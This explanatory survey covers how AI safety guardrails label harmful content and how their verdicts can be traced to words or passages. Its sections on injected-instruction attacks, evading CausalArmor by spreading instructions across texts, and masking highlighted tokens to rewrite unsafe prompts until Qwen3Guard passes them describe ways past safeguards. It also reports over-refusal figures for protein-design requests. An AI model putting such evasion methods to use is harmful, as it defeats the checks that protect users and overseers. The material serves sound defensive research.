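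Results for fixed categories are similar. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports that its guard for text and images chose the right one of 15 categories for 76.7% of 3,900 harmful items, compared with 73.3% for GPT-5.4. The guard's most frequent confusion was labelling unfair content as toxic. Merging these two related categories would fix few errors, because this confusion accounted for only 26 of the 910. *ProGuard* (2025), another guard whose categories are scored separately from its verdicts, named the category more accurately than every Llama Guard model it was compared with.

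Narrower categories may also be less reliable. OpenAI reports an AUPRC for each category, which summarizes how well the model finds real cases without false alarms across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1. Every subcategory scores below its parent category. Harassment scores 0.832 and threatening harassment 0.637, while self-harm scores 0.841 and instructions for self-harm 0.673. Part of the drop may occur because subcategories have fewer real cases, which lowers AUPRC even when the model is equally good at identifying them. The figures date from the model's release in September 2024, although OpenAI's document is from June 2026.

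### Overlapping and incompatible lists

Some label errors come from the categories themselves. Microsoft lists "bullying and intimidation" under both violence and self-harm, and "harassment and bullying" under hate. Its example of medium-severity self-harm is a message that calls someone worthless and tells them to kill themselves, while its low-severity example is from a grieving person who has thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. A monthly count of self-harm findings would therefore combine messages from bullies with messages from people in distress, unless the operator also recorded the severity and who was speaking.

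OpenAI defines its categories differently. It classes abuse based on race or religion as hate, but similar abuse of chess players as harassment, because they are not a protected group. The bullying message in Microsoft's example would fit OpenAI's definition of harassment as well as self-harm. Changing the guard can therefore change the label even when both guards block the same text.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes merging nine datasets in which similar violations had different names and some texts were labeled only safe or unsafe. The researchers first aligned the names into 19 categories, then merged those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, leaving 15. Converting the old labels to the new categories introduced errors, so they had three language models label every text again. At first they accepted a label only when all three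 models agreed, which settled 20,133 texts. A guard trained on such data learns distinctions that depend partly on how its developers renamed and merged the categories.

The same category name can cover different conduct. Kang and colleagues note that a privacy violation means something different on social media than in a personnel department. They collected more than 400 risk categories from over 150 policy documents and found that guards' performance varied widely from one field to another. On texts about financial wrongdoing such as fraud and money laundering, Azure's filter had an F1 score of 0, unsurprisingly, since its main categories are hate, sex, violence and self-harm. Llama Guard 4 scored 58.5 on the same texts and Google's 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored 1.9. Guards from different makers can therefore also disagree about the verdict itself, and an operator who finds no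 fraud labels in a log can't conclude that there was no fraud.

A guard could in principle report that a harm fits none of its categories. *ProGuard* tests this by having the model first determine whether a risk belongs to any existing category and, if it does not, propose a name for a new one. A developer would learn more from such a name than from Anthropic's null, though someone would still have to check that the name described the text.

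### Labels added after the verdict

When a category crosses its own threshold and causes a block, the label identifies at least which score was responsible. Other guards decide first and label afterwards. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard that predicts separately whether a text is safe, which harm category it belongs to and whether it uses a known jailbreak technique. Fixed rules then combine the predictions. A harm category can turn "safe" into "unsafe", but it can never turn "unsafe" into "safe". Leaving aside the jailbreak prediction, a text can end up blocked in three ways:

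| Safety prediction | Category prediction | Verdict | Role of the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | violence | unsafe | caused the block |
| unsafe | violence | unsafe | not needed for the block |
| unsafe | benign | unsafe | no harm category to report |

A reader can't tell the first row from the second if the log contains only "unsafe, violence". A developer could prevent the block in the first row by correcting the category prediction, but in the second row the same correction would remove the label and leave the block in place.

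Llama Guard's category codes also may not show why it reached its verdict. It writes the code after the word "unsafe", so the code cannot have influenced that word. The model may have recognized violence internally before it wrote "unsafe", but the output doesn't show whether it did. Because the guard reads its policy from its instructions, a tester can delete the named category and run the same text again. If the verdict changes to "safe", the category mattered. If the guard still answers "unsafe" but gives another code, the first category was not the whole reason, although this can also happen when categories overlap and both apply. Feng and colleagues similarly changed a rule during training while keeping the agent's actions fixed. But their reward checked only the verdict and the list of rules, and they note that they did not verify the accompanying analysis.

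In either case, the label doesn't show which part of the text it applies to. *PGuard* therefore labelled separate segments of each training text, a compromise between giving the whole text one label and paying to label every word.

### One label for nearly every refusal

Coarse labels are least useful when almost every blocked request gets the same one. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 requests about protein design to 19 language models in May 2026, five times each. The requests came in sets of three that described the same task with different proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, and one that was a toxin or came from a tightly regulated organism. Three other language models judged the replies and assigned each refusal one of 16 reason codes. Of 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's four models, 2,218 (99.8%) received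 the code "safety_policy".

The researchers' judges assigned this code; Anthropic did not return it. The procedure also gave it automatically to some replies that a content filter had blocked, so part of the uniformity may come from the coding rule. The study measured replies received through the companies' interfaces, which may mix guardrail blocks with trained refusals. Weidener and colleagues think the pattern fits a small set of standard refusal messages better than reasoning about each case.

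Such a code reveals little. If a service used 16 codes equally often, learning the code for a refusal would provide 4 bits of information, as much as answering four yes-or-no questions where either answer is equally likely. When 99.8% of refusals fall under one of the 16 codes, learning the code provides at most about 0.03 bits on average.

The reason code was the same for every refusal, but refusal rates varied widely by task. For harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. For the pathogen proteins in the middle tier, they refused every request in seven of the eight kinds of task, but only 35.0% of requests to write analysis scripts. Weidener and colleagues found this pattern only by comparing matched requests.

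Anthropic's newer models return more specific categories than this, but how much these help depends on the user. For a company with many kinds of customers, "bio" distinguishes blocked biology requests from blocked hacking requests. A protein designer whose requests all concern biology would probably see "bio" after almost every block, and would have to change the protein or the task and retry to find out which one caused the block.

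## How can the words behind a verdict be found after the fact?

Anyone who can run a guardrail repeatedly can look for the words behind its verdict, even if it returns only a score. Researchers call the methods for this "post hoc" because they explain a finished model without retraining it. The survey *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025) divides them into two groups. Some alter the text and observe how the output changes, which works on any model, while others use gradients, which requires access to the model's internals. All the methods below give each word a credit, which is a number for how much it contributed to raising the score.

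### Leaving out one word at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes each word in turn and records how far the score f falls:

credit of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

The deletion test can be applied to every word separately. This needs only the guard's scores, and a text of n words takes n + 1 runs. The ten-word Python question would take 11, and "kill" would again get 0.64. Deleting words would still leave broken sentences.

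The scores have to be fine enough to show a change. A service that reports four severity levels, as Azure's does, will return the same level after most deletions. Scores very close to 0 or 1 cause a similar problem. If deleting a word lowers the score from 0.999 to 0.99, the word gets a credit of only 0.009, although the odds of "unsafe" have fallen from 999:1 to 99:1. The logarithm of the odds shows this change more clearly, falling from 6.9 to 4.6.

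Leave-one-out also inherits the deletion test's trouble with evidence that occurs twice. Suppose that in "How do I kill or terminate this process?" either verb is enough for a block at a threshold of 0.5:

| Verbs present | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.06 |
| "kill" only | 0.68 |
| "terminate" only | 0.68 |
| both | 0.72 |

Deleting either "kill" or "terminate" alone lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.68. Leave-one-out therefore assigns each verb 0.04, although together they raise the score by 0.66. The low values are correct in that neither verb is necessary while the other is there. But a developer who took 0.04 to mean "unimportant" would look for the cause elsewhere in the sentence and not find it.

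### Shapley values and LIME

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by adding words instead of only removing them. Start with none of the words, add them one by one in some order, and note how much the score rises when each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. In a formula, where R is any set of the other words and |R| is its size:

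φ(i) = Σ over all R of [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(R with i) − f(R) ]

The two verbs can be added in only two orders. If "kill" is added first, it raises the score by 0.62, from 0.06 to 0.68. If it is added second, it raises the score by 0.04. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.33, and "terminate" has the same value by symmetry. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.66, as Shapley values always do.

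The disadvantage is that an exact calculation needs the score of every possible selection of words. For n words that takes 2ⁿ runs, which is 1,024 for ten words and over a billion for thirty. SHAP, a widely used family of methods that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, approximates the values instead. A common shortcut is to try a limited number of random orders, each of which takes about n runs.

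Shapley values can also be identical for two filters that respond differently when a word is deleted. Suppose a second filter reacts only when both words are present, scoring 0.06 with neither, 0.08 with either alone and 0.72 with both. The Shapley value of each word is again (0.02 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.33, but a user who deleted one word would get past this filter and not the first. Leave-one-out gives each word 0.64 for this filter and 0.04 for the first, so it is worth the few extra runs to report both measures.

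LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, makes many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the guard on all of them. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the score from the words present:

predicted score = w₀ + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here eᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ is the word's credit. The fit usually includes a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, so that only a few words get any credit. Like the Shapley value, LIME needs only scores, and the user decides how many copies to score. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 copies in its experiments with one version of LIME, whose default is 64.

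LIME gives the two verbs 0.33 each if all four versions of the question count equally and there is no penalty. But the fitted formula then predicts 0.865 for the full question, which scored 0.72, because a sum of separate weights cannot represent that either verb is enough. Many versions of LIME count copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. In the extreme case, only the original and the copies missing one verb count, and the credit drops to 0.04 each. The same verdict can produce different highlights depending on a setting that readers never see. Islam and Surdeanu warn that LIME and SHAP explanations may be unfaithful because the methods are applied from outside to a finished model.

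### Gradients

A guard turns each word into a list of numbers before processing it. Anyone who has the guard's weights can calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies the two together:

credit of word i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the word's list of numbers. This takes one run of the guard and one backward pass, the calculation that developers also use in training. It is cheap even for long texts, but it is impossible for outsiders when a company keeps the weights to itself.

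The method fails on the two verbs for much the same reason as leave-one-out. Let a and b run from 0 (verb absent) to 1 (verb present), and suppose the score varies smoothly between the four values in the table:

f(a, b) = 0.06 + 0.62a + 0.62b − 0.58ab

With both verbs present, the slope for either one is 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04. The score has levelled off, so a gradient measured at that point does not reflect the earlier rise.

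Integrated gradients measure the slope along the whole climb. The method starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as a text of blanks, moves in a straight line to the real text, and averages the gradients on the way:

credit of word i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over several steps, each of which requires a run and a backward pass. For the two verbs, the slope is 0.475 a quarter of the way along and 0.185 three quarters of the way along. The average is 0.33, the same as the Shapley value. The credits again add up to the difference between the scores of the text and the baseline. However, the intermediate points don't correspond to real text, because a word like "kill" can't be half present, and the result also depends on the baseline.

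| Method | Access needed | Runs for n words | Credit per verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | scores | n + 1 | 0.04 |
| LIME, all copies equal | scores | one per copy | 0.33 |
| Shapley, exact | scores | 2ⁿ | 0.33 |
| Shapley, sampled | scores | about n per random order | close to 0.33 |
| Gradient times input | weights | 1, with a backward pass | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | weights | one per step, with backward passes | 0.33 |

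### A guard that compares two labels

Most guard models take a text and predict a label. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, turned this around. Their LLaDA-Guard takes each label in turn and estimates how probable the text would be if that label were true. Its score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

If s is positive, the text is more probable under "unsafe" than under "safe", and the guard's verdict is "unsafe". An s of 0.94 means the text is about 2.6 times as probable under "unsafe". If both labels are equally common, this corresponds to a score of 0.72 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

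The probabilities come from a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides instead of writing from left to right. The guard hides a random 15% of the tokens and measures the probability the model gives the actual tokens under each of the two labels. It does this for three random selections and averages the results. To judge a chatbot's answer, it hides only parts of the answer and leaves the user's prompt visible.

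Lek and colleagues argue that an ordinary guard can succeed in training by picking up any feature that separates safe from unsafe examples, while theirs has to account for the whole text. Their guard classified text about as well as the best existing guards, with an average F1 score of 84.9 on six test sets, compared with 84.8 for WildGuard and 82.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard. It was right on 87.9% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito, compared with 77.0% for WildGuard, 80.2% for Qwen3Guard and 94.8% for Llama Guard 3.

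To find the words responsible for a verdict, LLaDA-Guard uses leave-one-out with masks:

credit of token i = s − s with token i masked

Masking suits this model better than most because the model was trained to fill in masked text. Since s is on a logarithmic scale, differences between masked versions remain measurable even when the verdict is nearly certain. But the original question and every masked version each need their own estimate of s, so at six passes per estimate, a ten-token question would take 66 passes. The two-verb problem also remains, since the method still removes one token at a time.

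### The same words in a different place

Lek and colleagues also fed several guards a prompt about someone's credit card details, piece by piece from left to right, and tracked the score. In the guards that process text from left to right, the score depended heavily on the phrase "credit card details". Moving that phrase within the prompt could reverse the verdict.

They then tested this on a larger scale by placing the decisive words at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and adding more and more harmless filler. Several of the left-to-right guards performed much worse when the decisive words came early in a long prompt. LLaDA-Guard performed close to its best wherever the words were.

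If a guard blocks one version of a prompt but allows another with the same phrase elsewhere, highlighting the phrase shows only part of the cause. A tester can check for this by moving the highlighted words without changing the prompt's meaning, then running the guard again. Position can also distort leave-one-out, because deleting a word shifts all the later words forward, and some of the change in score may come from that shift. Masking the word instead keeps the other words in place.

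Lek and colleagues also measured how much the prompt affects a guard's verdict on the answer, the weakness that *HaloGuard 2.0* describes. In 250 pairs, they attached the same safe answer to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, and asked each guard to judge the answer. The unsafe prompt raised the share of answers judged unsafe by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 30.8 for WildGuard and 6.0 for LLaDA-Guard. The share hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging answers.

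### Does a successful rewrite show that the right words were found?

Lek and colleagues tested their highlights by using them to rewrite unsafe prompts. They masked the highest-ranked tokens, used LLaDA-Guard to fill the gaps under the label "safe", and ran Qwen3Guard on the result. If Qwen3Guard still flagged the prompt, they masked more tokens, up to a fixed limit. In one example, the prompt "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" became "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe".

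With the largest budget, a reported average of 60.7% of prompts became safe. The results for the three test sets are 99.0% on XSTest, 55.0% on ToxicChat and 17.0% on OpenAI's moderation set, which average 57.0%, so the published average appears to be too high. Neither average reflects the large difference between XSTest, where nearly every rewrite worked, and OpenAI's set, where most failed.

The rewrites read as ordinary sentences, so they avoid the main objection to deletion tests. But their success doesn't prove that the highlights were faithful. LLaDA-Guard fills every gap with something that fits a safe text, so it might make many prompts harmless even if the gaps were in the wrong places. Masking the same number of random tokens would show how often that happens, but Lek and colleagues don't report this comparison. The rewrites are also judged by a different guard, Qwen3Guard. Its verdict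 shows only whether it classifies the new text as safe, whereas faithful highlights must mark the words that raised LLaDA-Guard's own score.

A test that counts any safe rewrite as a success also cannot detect unnecessary highlights. In the end-of-the-world example, the rewrite replaced "cause", "end" and "world", but changing "cause" to "prevent" would have been enough. "World" may have been highlighted without mattering much, and the new question has little to do with the old one. A failed rewrite doesn't prove that the highlights were wrong either, since a long prompt may contain more harmful material than the budget allows the rewriter to replace.

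Lek and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which tokens LLaDA-Guard should replace, using the same model to fill the gaps and the same judge. At the smallest budget, leave-one-out masking made 37.6% of prompts safe, compared with 21.3% for attention weights. Since only the choice of tokens differed, masking evidently found better places to edit. The comparison with other guards is weaker evidence, because their tokens were chosen by attention alone and LLaDA-Guard filled the gaps for all of them. It may be particularly good at filling gaps it chose itself. Lek and colleagues call the rewriting experiment a proof of concept.

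### Finding a hidden instruction in a long document

Prompts in these tests are mostly short, but a guard may also have to screen a web page or a report of many thousands of words. Attackers hide instructions in such documents to take control of the model that reads them, an attack known as prompt injection. The newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers, in white or tiny type, to get favourable reviews from AI systems. For long documents, it is usually more useful to trace a verdict to a passage than to single words, and the number of times the guard must be run becomes a serious problem.

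Wang, Zou and colleagues tested the standard methods under conditions that closely resemble the two-verb example. They took documents averaging about 11,000 words, inserted the same malicious instruction five times, and divided the text into 100-word passages. They then used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the model's wrong answer. The methods were explaining the main model's output, so the figures don't carry over directly to a guard, but the calculation is the same with a guard's score in place of the answer's probability.

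| Method | Share of named passages that were malicious | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 |
| Shapley, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 455.9 |
| LIME | 0.72 | 410.7 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4.2 |

(The gradient method here added up the sizes of the gradients in each passage, without multiplying by the input.)

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction always left four others, so more computing time would not have helped. Shapley values were limited mainly by having too few random orders. With 20 orders, the share rose to 0.95, but each document took about half an hour.

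Showing the model each passage on its own was fast and accurate because every copy of the instruction worked by itself. Wang and colleagues also split an attack into two passages that worked only together. One gave Bob's favourite phrase, and the other contained an instruction to output it. Testing passages individually found 14% of the malicious passages in this attack, while their method, TracLLM, found 95%. TracLLM scores large groups of passages, discards the least important groups, splits each remaining group in half and repeats. This takes far fewer runs than scoring every passage.

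TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of a passage's contributions across the random orders. In the two-verb example, keeping only each verb's larger contribution would give each a score of 0.62, for a total of 1.24, almost twice the actual rise. Such scores are still useful for finding the passages responsible, but they no longer measure how much each one contributed.

Attention has a similar problem. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *AttnTrace* that when several passages push a model towards the same answer, the model spreads its attention among them and each looks less important. They reduced this effect by repeatedly sampling 40% of the passages, so that fewer competing passages appeared together, and by counting only the five tokens in each passage that received the most attention. On the same documents as in the table, 99% of the passages they identified were malicious,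 and the method took 21.7 seconds per document. In a test on an 18,350-word paper with a hidden instruction to praise the paper, AttnTrace took 36.2 seconds and ranked the passage containing the instruction first.

Finding the influential passages first can also correct a guard's errors. DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, had not been trained on long documents and flagged every clean one in the AttnTrace experiments. Given only the three passages that had most influenced the main model, it flagged 6% of the clean documents but then missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on their type.

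*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead searches with the detector itself. It divides the document into segments wherever the meaning changes sharply, then looks for the shortest opening stretch that the detector flags. With eight segments, it might first test segments 1 to 4, which pass, then 1 to 6, which the detector flags, then 1 to 5, which it also flags. Adding segment 5 therefore changed the verdict. The method removes that segment and repeats the search until the detector accepts what is left. Because it keeps searching after the first trigger, it would find both verbs in the earlier example. A further step uses a small language model to find parts of the attack that contain no instruction, which detectors tend to miss.

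On seven kinds of attack, the text PromptLocate marked overlapped almost completely with the text the attackers had inserted, scoring 0.94 to 0.98 out of 1. Leave-one-out and Shapley values, which Jia and colleagues applied to the main model's response, scored between 0.21 and 0.78. PromptLocate's search worked even though the detector, without extra training, missed 81% of the malicious segments when it saw them one at a time. A segment of a long document can look harmless alone but still change the verdict when the detector reads it in context.

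These overlap scores, like agreement with human markings, measure whether the method found the harmful text, which may not be the text that triggered the detector.

### Tracing an agent's action to its source

An AI agent reads emails and web pages and then acts, for example by sending money, so an injected instruction can do direct harm. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use leave-one-out as the guardrail itself. Before an agent takes a sensitive action, their system removes the user's request and each piece of outside text in turn, and measures how much less probable the action becomes:

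influence of X = [ log P(action | everything) − log P(action | everything except X) ] / length of the action

If any outside text has more influence than the user's request, the system cleans that text and has the agent decide again. To keep the delay short, it runs all the altered versions together on a smaller model, so it measures influence only on that model. In one test with adaptive attackers, the share of successful attacks fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could evade the guard by spreading their instructions over several texts, so that leave-one-out finds little influence from each.

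A high influence score can also be accurate and still lead to a wrong verdict. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The tool's output has to influence the payment, but the user chose the recipient. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 such cases and changed only whether the necessary detail came from the user or from a legitimate tool. They reconstructed CausalArmor's measure from its published description because the code was not available. Moving the detail to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, moving the detail changed the score more than replacing the authorized action with an unauthorized one.

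*AttriGuard* (2026) is designed to count a tool call as suspicious only if outside text influenced it beyond what the user's request warrants. In tests by Ahad and colleagues, it blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of the matching unauthorized ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A reviewer would have to compare an action with the user's request to tell whether it was authorized, and no measure of influence makes that comparison.

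## Can a filter be trained to mark the words itself?

LIME and SHAP can need hundreds of runs of a guard to explain one verdict. A guard with a second output for individual words could mark the relevant words in the same run that produces the verdict. Developers need texts with the right words marked to train that output, and what the guard learns to mark depends on where those marks came from.

### Human markings of abusive posts

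Early collections of this kind came from research on social media. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) gathered 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab and paid three people per post to label it hateful, offensive or normal. If most chose hateful or offensive, two or three people also highlighted the words, usually five or six, that justified the label.

Mathew and colleagues then trained some models to concentrate their attention weights on the highlighted words, and to spread them evenly over normal posts. These models were less biased against the groups that abusive posts target. But even models that classified posts very well did not score high on plausibility or faithfulness. For one hateful post, LIME showed that a BERT model relied on several of the words people had highlighted but still mislabeled the post as "offensive".

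*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition on the same problem, using 10,629 news comments that most raters had already judged toxic. New raters highlighted the parts responsible, and a character counted as toxic if a majority had included it. The best of 91 teams reached an F1 score of 70.8 out of 100, and the median was 67.6. A simple list of words that were often highlighted in the training data scored 65.0, because most of the highlighted spans were single words, such as "stupid" and "idiot". A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a system uses context, which it needs to distinguish "killing a process" from "killing a person".

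Some toxic comments had no span marked as toxic. One was "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove", although a reader might well have marked "despicable piece of trash". Raters could also tick a box to label the whole comment toxic instead of highlighting part of it. A guard that must always highlight something would produce false evidence for such texts.

The choice of score also matters, because a method can look good on one measure of agreement with human markings and mediocre on another. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of explanations for hate speech detection, reports a correlation of only 0.01 on HateXplain between two common measures of this agreement, one based on overlapping spans and the other on how the words are ranked.

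### A label for harmless words

*REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) provides similar data for prompts to language models. It labels spans in 6,011 prompts, about half of them safe, with 14 labels for harmful acts and things, six for their targets, and one for expressions that only look harmful. Spans can be nested. In "Explain how to steal from a church", "steal from a church" is labeled as a crime and "church" as its target. In "How do I kill the lights?", annotators mark "kill the lights" as harmless and are told not to mark "kill" as a crime. The paper also gives the Python question as an example of a "doubtful" prompt, a class for safe prompts that guards often block by mistake.

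People annotated the first 1,000 prompts by hand. A language model then drafted the annotations for the rest, and people corrected them. About 12% of the final prompts are paraphrases that another model wrote to add examples to rare categories.

Piano and colleagues trained several language models to output a verdict and a list of labelled spans. The best, based on Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 0.84 for finding the spans and 0.77 when the label also had to be right. GPT-4o-mini, which was given only a few examples, scored 0.63 and 0.41. Much of the difficulty was in telling similar categories apart. When models mislabelled offensive language, for instance, they marked it as hateful or discriminatory about 45% of the time.

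The harmless spans also improved the verdicts. Piano and colleagues trained three versions of each model and tested them on OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous:

| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 68% | 68% | 66% |
| Verdicts and harmful spans | 64% | 73% | 69% |
| Verdicts, harmful and harmless spans | 82% | 83% | 70% |

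The figures are the shares of harmless prompts each model accepted. Marking only the harmful spans slightly lowered Gemma's share, and marking the harmless ones as well raised it substantially. That gain may be smaller than it looks, because the paper's main comparison gives 75% for the fully trained Gemma on the same test. Adding the harmless spans hardly helped Mistral.

Seven people also rated the Gemma model's spans for 100 malicious prompts, giving them an average of 2.89 out of 3 for "faithfulness". But the raters judged whether the spans justified the verdict, so they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. The sample had no harmless prompts, so it couldn't show whether the model marks the right words when it blocks one by mistake.

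Two smaller models in the study, NuNER Zero and GLiNER, connect the spans to the verdict more directly. They only extract spans, and a fixed rule then classifies the prompt as unsafe if any span has a label other than "harmless". The highlighted span is therefore the reason for the block, as a matched word is in a word list. Only an experiment would show which words made the model extract that span and give it that label.

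This design loses little accuracy on ordinary prompts. On the AEGIS test set, both models had a verdict F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the trained Gemma. On adversarial prompts from another test set, WildGuardMix, they scored 0.49 and 0.56, while Gemma scored 0.79. This may be because a disguised request can contain no single phrase that looks harmful.

### One encoder with two outputs

Islam and Surdeanu's guard LEG produces the verdict and the word markings side by side. Both start from one shared encoder, whose list of numbers for word i (strictly, for token i) is hᵢ. One output layer, or head, combines these lists into a single summary v and classifies the prompt. The other head classifies each word separately:

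v = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

verdict = softmax(W v + b)

label of word i = softmax(W′ hᵢ + b′)

The α's are attention weights that add up to 1, and softmax turns raw scores into probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". The two heads have separate weights, W and W′, and the verdict head never receives the word labels. LEG could therefore block a prompt without marking any word, or mark "kill" in a prompt it allows. The heads share an encoder, so they are more likely to respond to the same features, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

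The training prompts came with verdicts but no marked words. Islam and Surdeanu had GPT-4o-mini mark the words by exploiting a known weakness of language models, which tend to accept whatever a question assumes. For every prompt, they asked the model two leading questions, one asking why the prompt is considered safe and the other why it is considered unsafe. Each question also asked for the words responsible. They kept the answers only if the model gave the correct verdict both times, which required it to contradict one of the questions.

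Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini why the prompt "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data" was safe, and also why it was unsafe. The model answered the first question by calling the prompt unsafe and listing "hack into" and "steal personal data". It answered the second by listing "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". Islam and Surdeanu labelled the words common to both lists, "hack" and "steal personal data", as unsafe and every other word as safe.

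This produced word labels for about two thirds of the prompts in two of their datasets, AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix, and for 86% in a third, ToxicChat. LEG learned only the verdict from the remaining prompts. The filtering seems worthwhile. Islam and Surdeanu also trained LEG on words that three other language models had all labeled unsafe, and compared both versions with a human expert's markings on AEGIS2.0. The largest LEG scored 66.1 when trained on labels from the leading questions and 52.1 when trained on labels from the three models.

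Training also increases the penalty for mislabelling a word that usually has the same label, but only when that label is the correct one. Suppose "kill" is labelled unsafe 90 times in the training data and safe 10 times. Its polarization is the difference divided by the total, or 80/100 = 0.8. If the model fails to mark "kill" in "How to kill someone?", the penalty rises by up to 80%. If it wrongly marks "kill" in "How to kill a computer process?", there is no extra penalty, because "safe" is the less common label for that word. Islam and Surdeanu argue that LEG can still learn such exceptions because it always processes words in context.

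Their results on XSTest, which contains the Python question, suggest that how often LEG wrongly flags safe prompts depends heavily on its training data. The largest LEG wrongly flagged 1.6% of the safe prompts after training on WildGuardMix, but 22.0% after training on AEGIS2.0. A developer would most want to know which words LEG highlights when it blocks a harmless prompt. That remains unclear because XSTest has no word labels, so Islam and Surdeanu did not evaluate the markings there.

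### What LEG's scores measure

On AEGIS2.0, the largest LEG marked words with an F1 of 79.6, compared with 45.9 for SHAP and 31.7 for LIME. LEG is also much faster because it needs only one run of about 15 milliseconds, while LIME used 1,500 altered copies of each prompt in this comparison.

The F1 comparison measures plausibility, specifically how well each method's explanations agree with labels derived from GPT-4o-mini's answers. LEG's higher score therefore does not show that its explanations are more faithful. LEG was trained on thousands of these labels, whereas LIME and SHAP used them only to set a cut-off. LIME and SHAP were also applied to a different guard, one trained only to give verdicts. A faithful explanation of that guard would lose points whenever the guard relied on words that the labels did not mark.

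The expert's markings are a more independent standard, although agreement with them also measures plausibility. The largest LEG scored 66.1 against them on AEGIS2.0, 58.4 on WildGuardMix and 50.4 on ToxicChat. GPT-4o-mini, which had supplied LEG's labels, scored 53.3, 54.9 and 51.0 when asked directly for the unsafe words. LEG therefore agreed with the expert more than GPT-4o-mini did on the first two sets. The test did not include LIME or SHAP.

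Some harms are also harder to tie to words than others. On copyright violations in WildGuardMix, a mid-sized LEG had a verdict F1 of 87.3 but a word F1 of 47.7, the lowest of 14 categories. A request to reproduce a whole novel, for example, may contain no single suspicious word.

For evidence of faithfulness, Islam and Surdeanu masked the one, two or three words that LEG had marked most confidently and measured its verdicts again:

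| Words masked | Verdict F1 on AEGIS2.0 | Verdict F1 on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| 1 | 66.1 | 83.9 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 80.2 |
| 3 | 37.8 | 77.7 |

In each column, the largest LEG was trained on the same dataset it was tested on. Suppose a guard catches 88 of 100 unsafe prompts and raises 12 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 88. If the false alarms stay the same after words are removed, an F1 of 37.8 means the guard catches about 26 of the 100, and an F1 of 77.7 means it catches about 71. On WildGuardMix, most verdicts would therefore stay the same without the three words marked as explaining them.

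The prompts seem to account for much of this. A LEG trained on WildGuardMix but tested on AEGIS2.0 scored 47.1, down from 81.6. WildGuardMix contains many adversarial prompts, which may spread the evidence over more than three words or repeat it.

This test had no random-word control. Random masking would probably not cut the F1 on AEGIS2.0 by 50 points, so LEG's markings very likely have some connection to its verdicts there. On WildGuardMix the drop was 10 points, and without a control it is hard to say how much of that came from choosing the right words. Masking the words picked by LIME, SHAP and LEG in the same guard would also have compared the three methods more fairly than their F1 scores did.

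### The token where an answer turns unsafe

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard has to detect when an answer becomes unsafe while a model is still writing it. To train it, the Qwen team needed to know the first token at which each harmful answer in the training data became unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains that the team automated this labelling because marking thousands of answers by hand, token by token, would have been slow, and people often disagree at that level of detail.

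First, the team cuts off the answer after each token and has several language models complete it in different ways. The generative version of Qwen3Guard then judges each completed answer. A token becomes a candidate if it judges at least 85% of the completions from that point to be unsafe or controversial. The team chose this threshold because it agreed well with human annotations.

This step alone tends to place the boundary too early. Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter and the answer begins, "Here is the letter. Dear neighbour, if you park here again, I will burn your car." The first four words are harmless, but nearly every completion of them might contain a threat, because the user asked for one.

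A second model therefore judges only the text of the unfinished answer. It would probably pass the text up to "I will" and flag it at "burn" or "car". The first token that fails both checks becomes the boundary. That token and all later ones get the label of the whole answer, unsafe or controversial, and all earlier tokens are labeled safe.

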